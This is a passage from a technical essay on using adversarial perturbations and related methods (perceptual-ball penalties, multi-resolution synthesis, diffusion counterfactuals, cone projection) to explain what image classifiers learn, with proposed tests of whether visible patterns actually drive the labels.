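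That pattern does not look like a frog, and Jetley and colleagues describe their patterns as simple structures with no clear connection to the class. This may be partly because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, as Park and colleagues' loop also failed for some CIFAR-10 classes. The method may matter too, because these patterns come from an average over the boundary, while the loop searches for the most effective perturbation.

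Often, both adding and subtracting the pattern raised the score for "frog". If the same holds for larger networks, it matters less that the channelling algorithm, as printed, seems to feed the network a negative of the pattern.

Jetley and colleagues also projected the photographs onto only the directions of highest curvature, and the networks often kept most of their accuracy. So the directions that make a network vulnerable are also the ones it uses to classify. When they projected an attack's gradient onto a chosen set of directions at every step, the attack needed only a small perturbation if the set included directions useful for classification, and a large one otherwise.

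Removing the vulnerable directions therefore also lowers accuracy. In one test, photographs were shrunk from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged again, which removes fine detail. Existing perturbations then changed 42% of AlexNet's labels instead of 100%, but accuracy also fell, from 58% to 48%. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the share of changed labels to 88%.

### A penalty on changes inside the network

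Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, start from the suspicion that ordinary perturbations exploit an instability. A tiny change in the pixels can grow from layer to layer until it changes the answer, without altering anything that a person would call a feature. For a photograph *x*, they look for an altered version *x*′ that minimises

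(*M*(*x*′) − *T*)² + λ′ Σ ‖*C*ₗ(*x*′) − *C*ₗ(*x*)‖² + λ ‖*x*′ − *x*‖²

*M* is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so it becomes negative when the label changes. *T* is the target value of *M*, usually −2. *C*ₗ is the output of layer *l*, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. In most experiments, λ′ was 10,000 and λ was 1.

Suppose two perturbations both bring *M* to −2 and have a squared length of 4. If the first changes the layers' outputs by a squared total of 0.03 and the second by 0.001, their scores are 304 and 14. The search strongly favours the second because it disturbs the network less.

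The altered photograph still looks the same to a person, but the perturbation now gathers on the object. Elliott and colleagues turn it into a map by averaging the squared changes over the three colour values at each pixel and, for most tests, blurring the result. They scored the maps in four ways:

- Localisation draws a box around the largest bright area and counts a failure unless it overlaps sufficiently with a box drawn by hand.
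- Deletion greys out the brightest pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls.
- Insertion restores the brightest pixels first to a blurred photograph and measures how quickly the score rises.
- Pointing checks whether the brightest point lies on the object.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
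| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

Multiplying the map by the gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41. The penalty helped on every test, but the lead over other methods in localisation is small. That lead may be slightly inflated, because the group chose which layers to penalise using 1,000 photographs that appear to be half of the 2,000 test photographs.

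The paper's *Supplementary Material* shows some failures, in which the maps highlighted children near a tricycle, the pipes of a rain barrel and people standing in front of an alp. These are errors only if the aim is to find the object. A classifier trained on photographs of children with tricycles may well use the children as evidence, and a map that highlights them would then be accurate. Comparing a map with a hand-drawn box can't show whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on context.

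The method uses no outside model, and its maps depend on what the network has learned. When Elliott and colleagues replaced the weights with untrained values, layer by layer from the top down, the bright areas moved to other objects and textures and eventually almost vanished. But no nail will appear in the maps, because they show where a classifier is sensitive and not what it has learned about a class.

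Adding the penalty to the universal loop might produce cleaner pictures. However, the perturbation presumably has to produce nail features in the deeper layers to make the classifier label a photograph of a lorry as "nail", and a heavy penalty there would suppress those features. Penalising only the early layers would be a sensible first experiment.

### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build an image from a stack of arrays of different sizes:

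image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(*P*ᵣ))

Each *P*ᵣ is an array of *r* by *r* pixels, with *r* ranging from 1 to 224. Resizing enlarges each array to full size, and tanh keeps the brightness between 0 and 1. The computation adjusts all the arrays together.

The stack can still produce any image, because its largest array could do so alone. The restriction comes from how each step spreads over the stack. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, with one coarse value that covers all four and a fine value for each. If the gradient is 1 at every pixel, the gradient for the coarse value is 4. Ignoring the tanh, a step of 0.1 times the gradient adds 0.4 through the coarse value and 0.1 through each fine value, so every pixel brightens by 0.5. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the gradient for the coarse value is 0 and each pixel changes by only 0.1, so this fine pattern grows a fifth as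 fast as the broad one.

The factor of five depends on plain gradient descent, which Fort and Whitaker use. Adam gives every value a step of about the same size, which would reduce the advantage in this example to a factor of two. Jalwana and colleagues' loop uses Adam, so adding a stack of resolutions to it might help less than the published pictures suggest.

Those pictures show volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night and recognisable national flags, all after 100 steps and without any training. Fort and Whitaker use one subject to show what each part contributes. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise. Averaging over three networks and over randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image gave some structure, and adding the stack gave a coherent picture. They report no recognition scores and say the quality varies between runs and descriptions.

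The experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the target is a written description instead of one of a fixed list of labels. Extra instructions also improve the pictures, and some of them push the image away from written words. Without these, CLIP tends to favour images that spell out the description. Such instructions make the picture look better by hiding a real tendency of CLIP, so anyone using the method to explain a model should leave them out.

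The stack adds very little outside knowledge. It favours the broad patterns that dominate photographs over fine ones, but contains no information about volcanoes or flags. This bias towards broad patterns could make a classifier that relies mainly on fine texture appear to rely on shape.

### Averaging over many networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, keep a single photograph and vary the network. Their perturbation is

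*V*(*x*) = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *V*ᵢ(*x* + noiseᵢⱼ)

where *V*ᵢ is an ordinary perturbation from network *i*, *m* is the number of networks and *n* is the number of noisy copies of the photograph given to each. With 270 networks and ten copies, each picture is an average of 2,700 perturbations. The noise mostly cancels, as it does in an average over images, and leaves whatever the networks share.

Untargeted perturbations showed what Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. The average contains the outline of the object in the photograph with light and dark reversed, so adding it reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. Targeted perturbations showed a generation effect, in which features of the target class appear.

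The recognition test is one of the best in this literature. Groups of twelve people each saw 50 averaged untargeted perturbations and chose a label for every one from a list of 20. Excluding the best and worst participant in each group, they picked the original photograph's label 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not one of the 270 networks, got 56% right on the same perturbations and 5.5% on perturbations from a single network.

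However, people recognised the class that was already in the photograph. A network's gradients depend on its input, so the outline of a frog may come from the photograph rather than from what the network has learned about frogs. Menn and colleagues left the perturbed images unclipped as a precaution, because clipping alone would have left a trace of the photograph in the perturbation. Repeating the procedure with untrained networks would show how much of the outline comes from the photograph.

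The generation effect is more relevant to pictures of what a network has learned about a class, but the evidence for it on ImageNet is only two examples. An image of a Siamese cat perturbed toward "tiger" gained orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes, and an image of a hen perturbed toward "cock" gained a larger and redder crest. The researchers deliberately chose similar classes. When the classes are dissimilar, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, so different networks produce different features, which cancel when averaged.

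An average over 270 networks also reveals little about any one of them. When scaled to the same size as the averages, perturbations computed on ResNet-50 alone reduced its accuracy to 0%, but left three other networks with accuracies between 58.5% and 67.5%. The averages, which included none of these four networks, reduced all four to between 10.5% and 16.5%. They were slightly less effective on ResNet-50 and much more effective on the others, as one would expect if averaging keeps the features that networks share and discards the rest.

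Training the same design many times from different random starting weights comes closer to explaining one classifier. Menn and colleagues did this with 100 networks on handwritten digits. For one of their three attacks, another network of the same design recognised 68% of the averaged perturbations, compared with 17% of single ones. Averaging brought no improvement for another attack, because the single perturbations were already fairly clear.

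### Confining the change to a region

A person can also draw a region of the image by hand and restrict the perturbation to it. After each step, the computation sets every value of the perturbation outside the region to zero, which is an exact projection onto the perturbations that leave the rest of the image unchanged. Channelling does something similar with a mask computed from the network's activations. A hand-drawn region lets a person test narrower questions, such as whether changing only the roof can change the classifier's label from "church" to "stupa".

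Menn and colleagues tested the simplest choice of region by cutting their averaged perturbations along the outline of the object. At a fixed change of 0.02 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the part on the object reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to 32–37%, depending on the attack. The part on the background, though slightly larger in area, reduced it only to 61–69%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the area where people see the object, although that area also contains faint noise.

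Generative models can repaint a region too. Blended Diffusion, for example, changes an image inside a mask, but the result depends on what the model can generate there. A fixed region also can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to include. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a mask around the hull will miss that feature.

### Diffusion models as filters

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can turn a very noisy image into a realistic one by removing the noise in many small steps. To explain a classifier, researchers add noise to a photograph, then remove it with the diffusion model, using the classifier's gradient at each step to nudge the image towards a target label. The aim is a counterfactual explanation, a realistic image that differs as little as possible from the original but to which the classifier assigns the target label.

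Standard classifiers aren't trained on such noisy images, so their gradients on them are poor. Most methods therefore use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image and compute the gradient on that estimate. When Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) removed this step in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the share of images that received the target label fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, and from 90% to 35% for the transformer Swin.

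Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's ACE method, introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), uses a diffusion model to filter an ordinary attack. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) explain that ACE is slow because it generates a clean image with the diffusion model and calculates the gradient back through the whole cleaning process. In their comparison on ImageNet, the ℓ2 version of ACE took about three minutes per image. It reached the target label for 81% of images when changing between zebra and sorrel horse, 95% between cheetah and cougar, and 97% between Egyptian and Persian cat.

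Farid and colleagues filter the gradient instead. Their diffusion model can predict noise with or without the class as an input, and the difference between the two predictions is a direction that makes the image look more like that class. At each position in a compressed version of the image, they measure the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient, and set the gradient to zero if the angle is too large. Suppose the limit is 45° and the diffusion model's direction is (1, 1). They would keep a gradient of (2, 1), which is about 18° away, and set a gradient of (2, −1), which is about 72° away, to zero.

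The filter made the images more realistic. Their score on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones improved from 21.7 to 14.0. But the share of images that received the target label dropped from 98% to 83%, so the classifier evidently responds to some of what the filter removes.

Work on these methods continues, including for large general-purpose models, as in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026).

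### Projection onto a cone

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that when a standard classifier guided the diffusion model, the images hardly changed, much as in an ordinary attack. They therefore added a robust classifier.

Let *v* be the gradient of the classifier under study and *w* the gradient of the robust one. The cone is the set of all directions within an angle α of *v*, and α is 30° in the experiments. If *w* lies inside the cone, the step follows *w*. Otherwise it follows

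⟨*u*, *w*⟩ *u*, with *u* = cos α · *v*/‖*v*‖ + sin α · *w*⊥/‖*w*⊥‖

where ⟨*u*, *w*⟩ is the overlap between the two arrays and *w*⊥ is the part of *w* perpendicular to *v*. The robust classifier's gradient is the one that moves. The classifier under study only sets the range of directions in which it may point.

In two dimensions, let *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 2), so that the two gradients have nothing in common. Then *u* = (0.87, 0.5), its overlap with *w* is 1, and the step is (0.87, 0.5). The first number is positive, so a small step still raises the target's score on the classifier under study. The second number comes entirely from the robust classifier. (If the gradients are more than 120° apart, the printed formula gives a step that lowers the target's score, but two gradients with so many values are unlikely to be that opposed.)

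By squared length, a step on the edge of the cone is three quarters *v* and one quarter *w*⊥. The quarter from the robust classifier probably affects the picture more than its size would suggest, because it follows visible edges and shapes and so can build up over many steps. The gradient of a standard classifier is mostly noise that changes from step to step, and the diffusion model tends to remove it.

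Väth and colleagues tested this by using an untrained network with random weights as the classifier under study. They made images for 300 photographs in six related pairs of classes, such as cheetah to leopard, and had other classifiers label them. The last two columns below leave out the robust classifier's labels, because the researchers also used that classifier to make the images.

| Classifier under study | Its own target rate, with cone | Its own, without | Other classifiers' target rates, with cone | Other classifiers', without |
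|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 38–43% | 6–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 36–54% | 5–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 41–64% | 6–28% |

A network that has learned nothing can't contribute leopard features, so they must have come from the robust classifier. Its contribution was not trivial, since the random network's rate was between a quarter and two thirds of ConvNeXt's when the same classifiers were used to evaluate both sets of images.

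Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the classifier under study doesn't give the target label. This would catch the random network, but it wouldn't solve the problem for real classifiers. Every step contains a large share of the classifier's own gradient, so the classifier will usually give the image the target label, wherever the visible features came from.

Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge images from three methods. The participants found the changes meaningful in 62% of the new method's images, compared with 48% and 39% for the other two. But the comparison used a robust classifier, which doesn't need the cone projection, so these figures support the diffusion procedure and not the projection.

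### Natural appearance and faithfulness

These results support the general objection that the more a picture depends on a generative model or a second classifier, the less it shows about the classifier under study. In an example from medical imaging, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a diffusion model guided by a standard classifier's gradients added hardly noticeable lesions to scans of healthy eyes, but still removed lesions from scans of diseased eyes. A doctor who saw only the removals might credit the classifier with knowledge of lesions that came from the diffusion model.

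The usual reply is that unrestricted perturbations are no better, because they produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on, a criticism that Elliott and colleagues describe as common. On this view, using a generative model keeps the question relevant because it limits the perturbed images to ones that could exist.

The reply is a good reason to restrict the perturbation, but not to prefer a restriction that contains knowledge of the classes. A penalty on internal features or a stack of resolutions also discourages strange inputs, and neither contains information about what a leopard looks like. Even if an image looks natural, whatever changed one classifier's answer to the target class may not do the same for others. Without the cone, ConvNeXt gave the target label to 83% of its images, while the other classifiers did so for at most 20%.

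How the helper intervenes also matters. Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all the class features would come from the classifier, but the robust classifier brings class knowledge back in. Farid and colleagues avoid this by letting the diffusion model's class knowledge block parts of the gradient without replacing them. This kind of filter is less likely to invent features, but it can hide ones the classifier uses. For example, if a classifier recognises a type of lorry by a watermark on its training photographs, the diffusion model may not associate the watermark with lorries and may remove it, even though the user needs to know that the classifier relies on it.

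The objection applies less to comparisons between classifiers than to single pictures. If the photograph, the diffusion model and the robust classifier stay the same, a consistent difference between two results should come from the classifiers under study. Similarities are weaker evidence. For example, Augustin and colleagues suggest from their pictures for "church" and "stupa" that three classifiers all treat roofs and towers as the most prominent features, but the same robust classifier helped to make all the pictures.

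A picture can also suggest ideas to test, whatever the source of its features. Farid and colleagues turned misclassified photographs into images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. One of these suggested that the network fails on young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads. To check this, the researchers found 50 photographs of young bald eagles online, and the network got 88% of them wrong. Because the check used real photographs, it doesn't depend on trusting the diffusion model. However, they don't give the error rate for adult eagles, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the missing white head.

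### Choosing a restriction

Using several resolutions is a sensible first choice for showing what one classifier has learned about a class, because it adds no knowledge of the class and can produce very clear pictures. Anyone who adds a helper should also run the whole procedure on a copy of the classifier with random weights, because if the target class still appears, it came from the helper.

| Restriction | What it needs besides the classifier | Best use | Main risk |
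|---|---|---|---|
| A few shared directions | Photographs | Finding patterns that affect many images | The patterns may be unreadable |
| Penalty on internal features | Only the photograph to explain | Showing where in a photograph the classifier is sensitive | The map doesn't show what the class looks like |
| Several resolutions | An assumption that broad patterns matter most | Clear pictures of a class | Hiding a reliance on fine texture |
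| Average over networks | Many other networks | Showing what networks have in common | Missing what is peculiar to one network |
| Chosen region | A person's choice of region | Testing one part of an object | Missing features outside the region |
| Diffusion filter | A generative model trained on similar images | Realistic before-and-after pictures | The generative model may add or hide features |
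| Cone projection | A robust classifier and a diffusion model | Comparing classifiers under identical conditions | The robust classifier may supply the class features |

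## Testing whether the visible pattern is what moves the model

A picture can contain a clear nail even when most of its effect on the model comes from something else, such as faint texture around the nail or inside its outline. The nail probably has some effect, because the loop builds the perturbation from gradients that favour the target label. But Adam's running averages and channelling can strengthen parts that matter little to that label, so how bold a shape looks is a poor guide to how much it contributes.

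### What the original papers measured

Jalwana and colleagues arbitrarily chose the target labels for their pairs of pictures made from different seeds, but they don't explain how they chose which pictures to print. They concentrate on VGG-16 because its patterns stay clear when resized. For ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, they print pictures for only two labels. All of this evidence consists of pictures, with no score. Leaving the target class out of the base set gives evidence about where the nail came from, but not about how it affects the classifier.

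In one check that did measure a response, Jalwana and colleagues gave perturbations computed for one network to other networks, and report that several of these networks assigned the intended label with high confidence. They don't give the scores, the number of perturbations or the number of failures. Akhtar and colleagues repeat the claim in 2021 and leave the details to a supplement. The success rates and leakage in their main text are for the fooling perturbations.

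The cross-model check makes it less likely that the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network. But it can't separate the effect of the nail from that of its surroundings, because the other networks receive the whole array. Networks trained on the same photographs could share a response to a texture as easily as to a shape.

### Scoring patches one at a time

Park and colleagues ran a more direct test on their ten-class ResNet-18. They cut 64 randomly placed squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each universal perturbation, added each square on its own to the test photographs, and recorded how often the network gave the target label.

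Under an ℓ2 limit, some patches have much larger norms than others, so a patch might affect the model more simply because its norm is larger. Park and colleagues therefore scaled every patch up to the norm of the strongest one. Patches made under an ℓ∞ limit already have similar norms, so they needed no scaling.

Under both limits, the patches that looked most like the target class had the highest success rates. This is the best evidence that the recognisable part of a perturbation affects the label, and the scaling rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

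The test's weak point is that the researchers judged for themselves which patches look like the target, knowing the label. They also show only the three best and two worst patches for each perturbation. The 64 patches cover the image about eight times over, so the three best could be overlapping views of the same bird's head. The test would be stronger if people who didn't know the scores rated all 64 patches and the researchers correlated those ratings with the success rates.

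The less recognisable patches also contribute. Success fell when Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest patches, and also when they replaced them with copies of the strongest. The weak patches must add something in combination with the rest that doesn't show up when each patch is scored separately, although Park and colleagues describe the boost as small.

In another experiment, however, they multiplied a perturbation for "bird" by larger and larger factors. Its success rate rose on the original network and on a second standard network, but a robust network never reacted to the whole perturbation or to any single patch, including the most bird-like one. The robust network did react to a perturbation computed for it, so it was not immune to all perturbations.

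Park and colleagues conclude that standard networks may rely on faint cues that people can recognise, such as a bird's head. The networks may instead respond to fine texture inside the head, which people overlook and robust networks ignore. The patch test fits both explanations, because a square that contains the head also contains that texture.

### Shifting the perturbation

A perturbation that works through its visible shape should still work after it is shifted, since a bird's head moved twenty pixels to the left still looks like a bird's head. Park and colleagues computed a standard perturbation towards "bird" for each of 256 test images, shifted it in steps of four pixels with wraparound at the edges, and tested it on the image it was made for. For shifts of more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. Universal perturbations, tested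 on all 256 images, kept some of their effect when shifted.

This looks like good evidence for a shape, but an argument in Park and colleagues' own appendix weakens it:

1. A universal perturbation works on most photographs, including a copy of a photograph shifted to the left.
2. Add the perturbation to that copy, then move the whole perturbed image back to the right. The photograph is now in its original position, and the perturbation lies to the right of where it started.
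3. Moving a whole image should hardly change the classifier's answer, so the label is still the target.
4. The shifted perturbation therefore works on the original photograph.

A fine chequered texture would pass this test as well as a recognisable shape would. The test distinguishes universal perturbations from single-image ones, but not visible signals from hidden ones. Moving only the bird's head and leaving the rest of the perturbation in place would be more informative.

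### Broad shapes and fine detail

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) separated the two kinds of signal by frequency. An image's low frequencies are its gradual changes in brightness, and its high frequencies are its sharp edges and fine texture.

The first test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, a hybrid looks more like the photograph that supplied the low frequencies. The network VGG19 more often gave the label of the high-frequency photograph. In one version, it did so 20.4% of the time and gave the other photograph's label 0.5% of the time. So the most noticeable content of an image doesn't necessarily determine the network's label. But the low-frequency part contained only patterns that repeat fewer than about ten times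 across the image, which leaves most outlines in the high-frequency part, so the result doesn't mean that the network ignores shape.

They then added a filter to the computation of an untargeted universal perturbation. Without the filter, the perturbation changed VGG19's label for 94.4% of images. When the filter removed everything that repeats fewer than about 30 times across the image, the perturbation was much less visible but still changed the label for 90.1%. Forcing the perturbation to be smooth reduced its success considerably.

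A perturbation that people can hardly see can therefore affect the model nearly as much as a clearly visible one. However, the filter was applied during the search, so the search could compensate for whatever the filter removed. The result therefore doesn't show how much the visible part of an ordinary perturbation contributes. Filtering a finished perturbation without recomputing it would test this.

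These perturbations also had no target label, but Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation towards "red panda" and tested it on different classes. It relabelled about 40% of the images in the most resistant classes, which tended to have fine repeated patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, and all of the images in the most vulnerable classes, such as plain white washbasins. Fine detail in a photograph seems to compete with the perturbation, which suggests that the fine detail in targeted perturbations matters too, though the evidence comes from one label and one network.

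### Trying the perturbation on another network

If a perturbation works because it contains a bird's head, it should also work on other networks that have learned to recognise birds. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tried them on two other networks, a ResNet-18 trained from a different random start and a VGG16. They counted only images that the perturbation had relabelled on the first network and that did not already belong to the target class. Universal perturbations transferred less well than standard ones for all ten classes, even though only the universal ones contained anything recognisable.

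This seems to contradict the high confidence that Jalwana and colleagues report across networks, but the two groups measured different things. Jalwana and colleagues classified the perturbation by itself, while Park and colleagues added it to a photograph, whose own content then competes with it. Invented logits for a second network show how one perturbation could pass the first test and fail the second, if we assume for simplicity that logits add:

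| Input to the second network | "Nail" | "Lorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation alone | 3 | 1 |
| Photograph of a lorry | 0 | 9 |
| Photograph plus perturbation | 3 | 10 |

The network labels the perturbation "nail" and the perturbed photograph "lorry". Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with standard ones and found that the universal ones did worse. Both their result and that of Jalwana and colleagues can be correct, because Jalwana and colleagues made no such comparison and used channelled perturbations.

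Park and colleagues take the weaker transfer to mean that universal perturbations make less use of the patterns that networks share, and they found a similar result with networks retrained on perturbed images. But a standard perturbation has to work on only one image, so it may push that image well past the point where the label changes. A universal perturbation of the same size may only just succeed on many images, and would then fail on a slightly different network even if both networks respond to the same bird's head. A fairer comparison would use perturbations that raise the target's logit by equal amounts on the first network.

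### Buildings that the model labels as cheese

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of people and a model disagreeing about a perturbation. The paper attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its text encoder does the same for each description, and CLIP chooses the description whose list is most similar to the picture's.

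The main attack has no target. It optimises one perturbation to make the encoder's output for a perturbed photograph as different as possible from its output for the original. Each step uses a few encoders from a pool of 16, 32 or 64, favouring those the perturbation has fooled least so far. No pixel value may change by more than 12 out of 255.

Many of the resulting perturbations look like buildings with nonsensical lettering, which is surprising for untargeted perturbations. As the pool grew, the perturbations became clearer and fooled encoders more often. Huang and colleagues note this correlation, but it doesn't show that the buildings fool the encoders, since enlarging the pool could improve both clarity and success rate independently.

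In an appendix, they added a perturbation to photographs from seven collections and recorded which labels an OpenAI encoder chose most often. The last column of the table below is not part of their results and gives a reason to treat some rows with caution.

| Collection | Most common labels | Does the list include buildings? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ship (87.6%), airplane (8.6%) | No |
| CIFAR-100 | Ray (99.2%) | Yes |
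| Food101 | Cheese plate (16.7%), grilled cheese sandwich (14.6%), cheesecake (12.4%) | No |
| GTSRB (road signs) | Ice warning (76.0%), stop (4.3%) | No |
| ImageNet | Jay (18.0%), dust jacket (3.4%), kuvasz, a breed of dog (2.9%) | Yes |
| Stanford Cars | Bentley Arnage (9.8%), Honda Odyssey (8.0%) | No |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Cheese factory (30.7%), trench (10.7%), discotheque (8.8%) | Yes |

In four of the collections, the encoder could not have chosen a building because the list of labels included none. The cheese answers in Food101 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although it is odd that three cheese dishes out of 101 foods account for 44% of the answers. CIFAR-100 gives the most convincing result, because its labels include castles, houses and skyscrapers, yet the encoder labelled almost every image as a ray (the fish). Huang and colleagues suggest that the ice-warning sign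 may resemble the texture of cheese, but they don't test this.

The disagreement is only partial, however. Huang and colleagues also print captions for three perturbed photographs, written by four larger models that use encoders of this kind. Eight of the twelve captions describe a book or album cover, which also fits "dust jacket", the second most common ImageNet label. Two of the photographs show only mountains and water, yet three of their eight captions mention a building or a city. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the encoder's output can contain information about buildings and lettering even when the nearest label is something else.

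Another experiment traces the visible pattern to the encoders. When Huang and colleagues used four CLIP encoders with extra training on captioned aerial images, the perturbations looked like aerial images whether the base set consisted of aerial images or ordinary photographs. A pattern can thus reflect a model's training without indicating which label the model produces.

None of this shows that people misread the pictures made with "nail" or "centipede" as the target. An untargeted search rewards any change that moves the encoder's output away from the original, so its result need not relate to the label "building", whereas a targeted search rewards only changes that move the output toward one chosen label. Huang and colleagues also made targeted perturbations for ten descriptions. When they used their largest pool of encoders, encoders outside the pool chose the intended description for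 80% of images on average. For the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", one model captioned a perturbed city skyline "A shark is flying over a city."

When nails appear for "nail" and centipedes for "centipede", the match between shape and target is evidence that the shape has something to do with the label, and each further matching class strengthens that evidence. But X-Transfer shows that a model need not associate a pattern with whatever people see in it. If a viewer sees a plank of wood behind the nail in a targeted picture, the classifier may not associate that part of the array with wood at all. The match also doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from the shape.

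### A test sequence for one picture

The tests above can be combined to examine a single picture, here one computed for "nail":

1. Show the picture without its label to several people, as Menn and colleagues did with their averaged perturbations, and ask them to name the object and draw round it. They should do this before anyone calculates a score.
2. Add the whole perturbation to a few hundred new photographs without nails, at its real size and with the sign used in the computation. Record the average rise in the "nail" logit. This is more informative than the success rate, which ignores any rise too small to change the label.
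3. Repeat with only the outlined area, and then with only the rest.
4. As a control, use an area of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the perturbation, scaled to the same norm as the outlined area.
5. Blur the outlined area and test the blurred version. Then test the fine detail that the blur removed.
6. Cut the outlined area into small tiles and shuffle them. This keeps much of the texture but destroys the nail.
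7. Repeat everything on a second network of the same design, trained separately.

The scores in this table are invented:

| Version added to the photographs | Rise in "nail" logit, network studied | Rise in "nail" logit, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perturbation | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Outlined area only | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Control area, scaled | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Outlined area, blurred | 1.5 | 0.9 |
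| Outlined area, fine detail only | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Outlined area, tiles shuffled | 3.5 | 0.6 |

On the network studied, the outlined area produces 6.0 of the total rise of 10.0, and the control area produces only 1.5 at the same norm, so people outlined the part that matters most. The effects of the perturbation's two parts add up to 8.5. The remaining 1.5 comes from combining them, much like the extra effect of Park and colleagues' weak patches.

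But the shuffled tiles still produce 3.5, more than half of the intact nail's effect, although nobody would recognise a nail in them. The arrangement of the parts adds only 2.5. On the second network, shuffling removes three quarters of the effect. Most likely, both networks respond to the shape of a nail, and the first also responds strongly to a texture that has little effect on the second. A caption saying that the first network recognises nails by their shape would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

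If the shuffled tiles instead scored 0.5 on the first network, the visible shape would account for most of the effect of the outlined area. If everything outside the outline scored 8, the nail would contribute little to the overall effect. Shuffling creates new edges between the tiles, so it is worth averaging several shuffles and trying more than one tile size.

The same measurements can show whether the picture is specific to nails. If the whole perturbation raises "nail" by 10 and "screw" by 9.5, the picture is better described as showing thin metal objects. If "screw" rises by only 2, the label "nail" is much easier to defend.

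## Testing whether the model uses the same pattern on real photographs

Patch tests can show that the nail heads in a perturbation raise the "nail" logit, but the classifier may still recognise nails in real photographs mainly by the wooden planks around them, so further tests must check whether it uses the nail heads there too.

Most such tests come from research on saliency maps and feature visualisations. A saliency map marks the pixels of a photograph that matter most to a classifier's answer. A feature visualisation is an image that researchers adjust, usually starting from noise, until it activates one part of a network as strongly as possible. Akhtar and colleagues report none of these tests for channelled and projected perturbations in the main text of their 2021 paper. When they added a fooling perturbation to live video from a phone, VGG-16 consistently labelled a coffee mug as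 a ping-pong ball, but this doesn't show that it relies on the same pattern when it labels a real ping-pong ball.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a picture shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers one block at a time, from the output back to the first layer, and compared each new saliency map with the original. This took 17 steps on the ImageNet network Inception v3.

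Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines in the photograph, which an edge detector can do without any training.

For two other methods, the result depended on the measure. A bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and the maps still matched the original well when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. A channelled perturbation could cause the same confusion, because some of its outlines may come from the seed photograph.

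Applying the test to perturbations means rerunning the whole loop on the randomised network with the same seed, base set and number of passes. A clear nail would almost certainly vanish, since random weights contain no information about nails, so passing the test would add little to what the picture already suggests. The test is more useful for vague shapes. If a caption describes thick curves as nails and the random network produces similar curves, the original curves probably come from the seed, the channelling or the network's design.

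Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network has to memorise its answers, and on new images it does no better than guessing. This version suits perturbations better, because the network has still learned from real photographs but the label "nail" was assigned to them at random. If its picture for "nail" contained nails anyway, that would be strong evidence that the method doesn't show what a network has learned about a class.

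Neither version tests whether the classifier uses a feature on photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomised-weights test to the vision transformer HiT and finds that its maps change a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still highlight regions the classifier doesn't use.

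### Planting a known feature

Checking whether a picture shows what a classifier has learned is easier if only one feature in the training images can reveal the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern of lines, one above the other in random order. Only the digit indicates the class. The trained classifiers were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square almost never changed their answers.

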